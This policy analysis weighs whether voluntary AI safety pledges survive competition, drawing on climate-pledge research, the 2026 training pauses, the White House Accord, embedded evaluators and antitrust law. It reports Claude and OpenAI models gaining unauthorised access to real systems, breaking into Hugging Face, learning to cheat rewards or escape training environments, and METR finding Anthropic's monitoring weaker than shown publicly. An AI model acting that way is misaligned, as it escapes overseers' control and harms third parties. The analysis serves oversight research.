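| Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | After the July incidents; both had resumed by 31 August | Models had reached real computer systems during tests |
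| Paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | After the July incidents; several weeks, and longer for some | The same incidents |

In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at practice tasks, which are grouped into training environments. It can learn to cheat if a task rewards cheating. Anthropic paused the environments it considered riskier and used the time to build a program that detects and blocks models' attempts to escape them. It did not report stopping all training. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning was running again, but some risky environments still needed human review.

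Serious incidents led to this pause. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

The engineers moved months before any of this came out. Product teams also paused most new features, and some researchers left model training for security work until they had met strict criteria for returning. Anthropic did not say how much this cost. If all 150 engineers spent three months on the work, that would be nearly 40 years of one engineer's time, plus whatever the delayed features would have earned. That is a real sacrifice for a company competing for customers, though a company whose main product is a target for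 hackers also has its own reasons to spend time on security.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may be the same pause that Voss attributed to a "Critical" risk rating. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at that level, so if Voss is right, OpenAI may have been keeping a promise rather than reacting to an accident.

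Both companies also limited some releases. In April, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Companies now sometimes give new models to selected partners first, but "neither is stopping", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* put it.

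The decision on Mythos is the hardest of these to explain as obedience to a pledge. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it removed the references to cyber operations, which Williams and Freund noted had never been a formal category. Two months later, it kept Mythos, its most powerful model, off general sale because of the danger from cyber operations. Anthropic also did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for any of the measures it described in August.

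Incidents prompted the summer pauses. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had acted on warning signs, such as a model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and on its own forecast of attacks. These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety concerns. But they don't show that pledges restrain companies, and the responses were small compared with the pause of months or years that the old policy might have required.

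Competition may also have been weaker than usual that summer. The two leading companies had similar accidents and paused within weeks of each other, so neither had much chance to get ahead. Both were reportedly preparing to list their shares, and another accident at that time would have been especially embarrassing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

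### Is climate a fair guide to AI?

Competition weakens pledges more when winning is valuable, cheating is hard to detect, and restraint remains expensive. On most of these points, AI pledges look more vulnerable than climate pledges.

| | Climate | AI | Where pledges face more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 countries and thousands of companies | A handful of leading developers | Unclear |
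| Prize for winning | Extra sales for dirtier producers | Possibly a lasting lead in a very valuable technology | AI |
| Measuring compliance | Tonnes of emissions | No agreed measure of carefulness | AI |
| Speed | National plans every five years | New models every few months | AI |
| Cost of restraint over time | Falls as clean energy gets cheaper | Falls for some safeguards, but not for delay | AI, for promises to pause |

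Having only a few developers should make agreement easier, since they can watch one another and meet easily. But each also has more power to spoil an agreement. Removing the US targets from the Paris Agreement barely changes projected warming, whereas one careless developer near the front of the field is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay.

The size of the prize is the least certain entry. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the winner takes everything, but no AI company has yet gained a lead that others could not close. But executives' beliefs matter more for a pledge than the actual prize, and a company that expects the next two years to settle the contest will act as if they will.

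Anthropic's August disclosures illustrate how hard restraint is to see. The company threw out three days of training in February, but the public only heard about it six months later, so a rival could not have known about the decision at the time, let alone matched it. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues could check many companies' abandoned climate targets against emissions data.

Restraint in AI does get easier in some ways. Anthropic can keep using the monitoring program it built during the pause, and it has published practices for outside testers to follow. OpenAI's disclosure of its own accident prompted Anthropic to look for similar ones, and OpenAI then shared details that helped Anthropic recreate parts of the attack in a simulation. This is close to what Hale expected of early climate action. But more capable models need stronger safeguards, so the total effort can grow even as each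 safeguard becomes easier to implement. And nothing comparable to cheap solar panels has reduced the disadvantage of waiting while a rival continues.

AI accidents can be easier to trace to a company than climate damage, an advantage the table omits. Nobody can trace a flood to a particular bank's loans, but everyone knew whose models had broken into Hugging Face. Because a developer loses trust and faces legal trouble over some of its own accidents, it has a selfish reason to be careful that a coal-burning company mostly lacks. This incentive is strongest for accidents that the developer would survive and be blamed for. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

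Climate pledges are therefore a reasonable guide to how AI safety pledges can fail in the way they are set and tracked. Companies in both fields set their own targets, assess their own progress and quietly drop inconvenient commitments. Even when they keep a pledge, they may have done the same without it. The banking alliance also shows that politicians can break up a voluntary agreement before competition does.

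Climate policy is a misleading guide to how much time there is to recover from a broken AI safety pledge. A country that misses its 2030 target can cut more by 2035, though the delay adds some warming, and will probably find clean power cheaper by then. A developer that skips a safeguard on a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The climate comparison also makes partial success look better than it would be in an AI race, where careful work by half the developers may not help if a careless one finishes first.

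## Can conditional promises, outside checks and law make pledges hold?

A developer that fears careless rivals needs a different remedy from a bank that Texas has threatened, and most of the available remedies address the developer's problem. Some make each party's restraint conditional on the others' restraint, and some penalize parties that stay out. Economists had developed both ideas for climate policy before AI developers began asking for something similar.

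### "I will if you will"

Suppose four AI developers want to agree on a minimum period of safety testing. Each names a number of weeks, and the lowest number binds all four. If they name 8, 8, 6 and 2, everyone has to test for at least two weeks. If the company that named 2 raises its number to 3, it has to test for another week, but so do its three rivals. A company can safely name 8, because it will never have to test for longer than its least cautious rival named.

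Economists call this a uniform common commitment. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested it in a Munich laboratory. Groups of four people each had money that they could keep or invest in a common project. Everyone gained if all four invested, but each person did best by investing nothing. They differed in how much money they had and how much they stood to gain. Before investing, those who wanted to could negotiate for three minutes, in one of three ways:

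- Individual pledges: each person promised an amount for themselves, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- A separate amount for each person: the negotiators had to agree unanimously on the whole list, as governments tried to do for Kyoto.
- One minimum for everyone: each person proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to all the negotiators.

The experimenters enforced the promises in some groups (212 people) and let people break them without penalty in others (152 people). The figures are percentages of the investment that would have been best for the group.

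| What people negotiated | Invested, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each person | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 78% | 52% |

With enforcement, negotiations over separate amounts failed to reach any agreement 57% of the time, which is the main reason they did badly. When all four people had the same money and the same gains, an equal split was obvious, and negotiating separate amounts did as well as a single minimum.

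The results without enforcement matter most for voluntary pledges. People who negotiated a single minimum invested more without enforcement (52%) than people with individual pledges did with it (45%). But they still invested 26 percentage points less than they had promised, compared with a gap of 31 points for individual pledges. The single minimum therefore raised both promises and investment but only slightly narrowed the gap between them. Enforcement also increased investment far more under the single minimum (31 points) than under individual pledges (11 points).

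A common minimum reduces the fear that others will exploit one's restraint, but it doesn't help when a party doesn't want restraint. If one developer names zero weeks, every developer is free to skip the tests. Karnofsky thinks some AI companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and those companies would presumably name zero. The rule also doesn't bind anyone who refuses to negotiate, as about one person in six did.

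The design also needs a number that means the same thing for everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a minimum carbon price. AI safety has no equivalent, because a careless company could spend its eight weeks on easy tests. Schmidt and Ockenfels also caution that results from four strangers in a laboratory may not carry over to real negotiations, where one reluctant country out of 192 could reduce the minimum to zero, so they suggest starting with a smaller group of willing countries.

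### Making it expensive to stay out

The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a group in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, the only stable clubs did almost nothing, much as in Barrett's model. At $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few percent brought in most regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff left many outside.

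The tariff works at low carbon prices and fails at high ones because each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Suppose a country sells the club $100 billion of goods a year and its exporters have to absorb a 3% tariff, at a cost of $3 billion. If cutting emissions at $25 a tonne costs the country $2 billion, it will join. If costs rise as they do in Barrett's model, a carbon price of $100 a tonne makes the total cost sixteen times as high, or $32 billion, and the tariff would have to exceed 32%. A club can therefore get wide membership more easily for a modest promise than for a demanding one. Nordhaus acknowledged that the club would also need changes to trade law.

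Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing those chemicals from non-members. A chemical company could no longer gain by moving to a country outside the treaty, because it would lose most of its customers. Every UN member state eventually joined. The trade restrictions don't fully explain this, since rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch and substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap.

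Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed the European Union a border charge for the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. They will start buying the certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge starts small and rises as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own factories, a process that ends in 2034. If an allowance costs €80 and a foreign mill emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, exactly matching the EU's benchmark, its European customer owes about €3 per tonne of steel for 2026 and €120 from 2034. A dirtier mill's customer owes more from the start.

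The charge removes a reason for weakening climate policy, because European steelmakers no longer need free allowances to compete at home with producers who pay nothing for carbon. It doesn't help them sell steel abroad. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

All three measures work because outsiders need something that members control. For AI, the obvious candidate is advanced chips. If chipmakers refused to supply any developer outside a safety agreement, staying out would harm that developer far more than a few weeks of testing would. But chipmakers would lose sales by refusing, so a law would probably have to require it.

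### Must a safety promise carry a sanction?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing for a large prize. Each chooses whether to promise safety, knowing that it can be punished if it promises and then cheats. An unsafe developer moves faster, by a factor s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

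Suppose taking risks makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the disaster risk is 50%, and two safe developers would each expect to win 50 from the race. Leaving out the model's smaller costs and benefits, the expected winnings are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

This is the same dilemma as in the two-firm testing game. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But developers who copy whoever is doing best will drift towards taking risks unless the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those two figures, they end up unsafe even though both would do better if both were safe.

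A regulator could punish all unsafe behaviour, but when the risk is below 33%, this would also slow down work that benefits both developers. Since nobody knows the true risk in advance, Han and colleagues let each developer say whether it will commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats loses speed as a penalty. One that openly refuses to commit is free to take risks.

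Han and colleagues conclude that the promise needs enforcement, either by the other developer or by an outside institution. In the table, a developer earns an extra 25 by cheating while its rival stays safe, so a promise changes nothing unless the penalty for breaking it is at least 25. Enforcement by rivals has a weakness, because punishing a cheat also slows the punisher, and a developer can keep its own promise while leaving the punishment to others. An outside institution doesn't have this problem because it isn't competing in the race.

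The argument for letting developers opt out depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's own winnings and harms nobody else. That may be reasonable for a product that fails, but a developer whose AI system could help cause a pandemic would be risking other people's lives. Once those losses are counted, taking the risk is good for society in far fewer cases, and the freedom to opt out is harder to defend. The model's penalties also apply only to developers who are caught cheating.

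### What the developers asked for in 2026

The AI employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July was a request to the US government and did not bind any company. Anthropic had already gone a little further in an essay that summer, in which its research institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same and there was a way to verify compliance. This is a weak conditional pledge, because an expectation is easier to abandon than a promise.

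On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

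Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second and third steps depend on other people. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, an incident he thought companies should treat as a warning about their own models. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to learn how to make models safer.

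This plan addresses two of the causes of erosion. If every leading developer slows down, none falls behind the others. They would also have more time to build safeguards that are infeasible at the current pace, such as security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought incompatible with developing AI quickly. But the only step Anthropic took alone was the one that doesn't slow it down much. That is consistent with its argument that pausing alone would be useless or worse, but a company unwilling to fall behind for the sake of safety would do the same.

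In his November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace overall. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps. He rejected a halt or pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead.

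### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI the same day.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, alongside Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. The two-page text sets out four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

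1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

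The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Zuckerberg called the pledge a start and an agreement "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Six competitors accepted the same list, so none can complain that it alone carries the burden, but the list contains only what the least willing of them would sign. The lowest proposal wins in the same way in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment.

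Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step towards an industry standard, with some questions still open. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* approves of the safeguards but argues that a pledge built on "believe" and "should" will not slow anyone down as long as racing pays better than safety. This criticism is right about the incentives but slightly unfair to the wording, since the companies state at the end that they are committed to the controls and audits.

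The third layer resembles the audits that the chemical industry added to Responsible Care. Those audits had no detectable effect on emissions, probably because companies still chose their own goals. An AI auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company likewise decides what those controls are intended to do. The company also picks the auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish what the auditor finds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits.

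An earlier arrangement was even harder to check. In August, leading AI companies agreed to let the government review frontier models under a voluntary framework that the administration did not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers or whether a company has complied.

At best, the accord makes it harder for a company to let a promise lapse without its own board noticing. It may also offer some political cover, because the Republican officials who broke up the banks' and insurers' alliances would find it awkward to attack a safety agreement that a Republican president had signed. The accord does not reduce what a company gains by moving faster, and it does not cover developers that did not sign, which include Mistral and every Chinese company. Nvidia could in theory refuse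 to sell chips to companies that ignore the accord, but none of the four layers gives it that role.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access since September, on terms described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had promised to do so before the accord, so the accord can't be credited with Anthropic's decision.

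| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Who | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

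Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and they act with the authority of the state, whereas METR can only report what it sees. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Employee-like access is still a large improvement on what outsiders had before. Wang and colleagues had to score companies on what the companies chose to publish, so they could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without disclosing that it had. People working inside OpenAI in 2023 could have found out within months that the Superalignment team was not getting the chips OpenAI had promised it, while the public learned this from anonymous sources only after the team had closed.

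METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report illustrates what outside checks can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their designers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

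METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but if that is because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, and Anthropic releases new ones every few months. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only someone with access to those examples could have discovered this, which supports Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic mostly grades its own risk reports.

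The review shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, a company on which it depends for access. It is less clear whether METR would stay willing if a company threatened to end that arrangement. One review also can't show that Anthropic will change anything in response.

Embedded evaluators mainly address non-delivery and silent lapse. They could also help with competition, though nobody has yet used them this way. Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay apply only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it warned it would often lack. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed, it could tell each of them whether the other was keeping a shared promise without revealing how capable the other's unreleased models were. Keeping that information private matters because, in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, knowing a rival's capability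 can increase the danger. Evaluators still couldn't check a developer that refused to admit them.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Even if the leading developers trusted one another enough to agree on a pause, their lawyers might tell them not to sign. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

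Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If one company's model fails, that company stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead compares three versions:

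| Version | Antitrust risk | Would it restrain rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Only through public pressure |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Intermediate: one company's failed test still reduces another's output | Yes, if the contracts hold |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High: a court could condemn it automatically | Yes, if they keep their word |

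Han and colleagues found that voluntary promises need enforcement to work, but enforcing a pause creates legal danger. A duty to notify the other participants, a way to verify that they have stopped and a penalty for cheating would make a pause hold. They are also evidence of an agreement, so they would help prove a legal case against the pause.

Safety might not be a defence, even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on strangers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it would owe three times the harm in damages. State attorneys general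 could also sue, even if the federal government had promised not to.

Felstead identifies two main legal routes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and new guidelines could describe the kinds of safety agreement that deserve full analysis under the rule of reason. Guidelines would be quick but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Congress could instead require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

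There is a good argument for keeping any exemption narrow, because a few companies already dominate frontier AI and an agreement to release models less often could also let them charge more for existing ones. Felstead opposes a general exemption for this reason. The White House accord mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't limit any company's output, but for the same reason it does little about the race.

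### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else the government could enforce.

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open |
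|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Nothing beyond those common powers that would bind a developer to a particular standard | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Approval comes at release, when the developer has already built the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

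A regulator's power to block a model addresses competitive pressure more directly than any voluntary measure, because a company that skips its tests can't be sure of reaching the market first. This effect would be strongest under the MONITOR Act, because a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before each release. But approval at release would not by itself stop a company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one, which is the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei most.

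The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining the other remedies. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not choose or dismiss them. Liability would reduce the gain from skipping safeguards by making developers pay for some of the harm their models do to others, though no company could pay for a true catastrophe. A legal limit on the pace of development would let companies slow down together without breaking antitrust law.

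The act could also take effect too late. Even if Congress passed it in December 2026, most of its measures would not start until June 2028. In February 2026, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of their models crossing critical thresholds within two years, before those measures would start. The bill is also unlikely to pass, since it has one Republican backer and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

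None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a company would still have to follow the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. But a federal regulator would be exposed to elections, unlike a contract or a market incentive. A later administration has already revoked the federal safety requirements that followed the 2023 White House commitments, and it could also revoke a regulator's rules or decline to enforce them.

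Congress also can't order a company in Beijing to stop training a model. It could restrict what that company sells in the United States or which American chips it buys, much as the Montreal Protocol's members closed their markets to outsiders. Those restrictions would cost the company money but might not stop it, especially if its government wanted the model for its own use. Amodei's third step is meant for this case, but so far it has produced little that could restrain anyone. In his November essay he welcomed a new US–China hotline, which would let one government warn the other after an AI incident.
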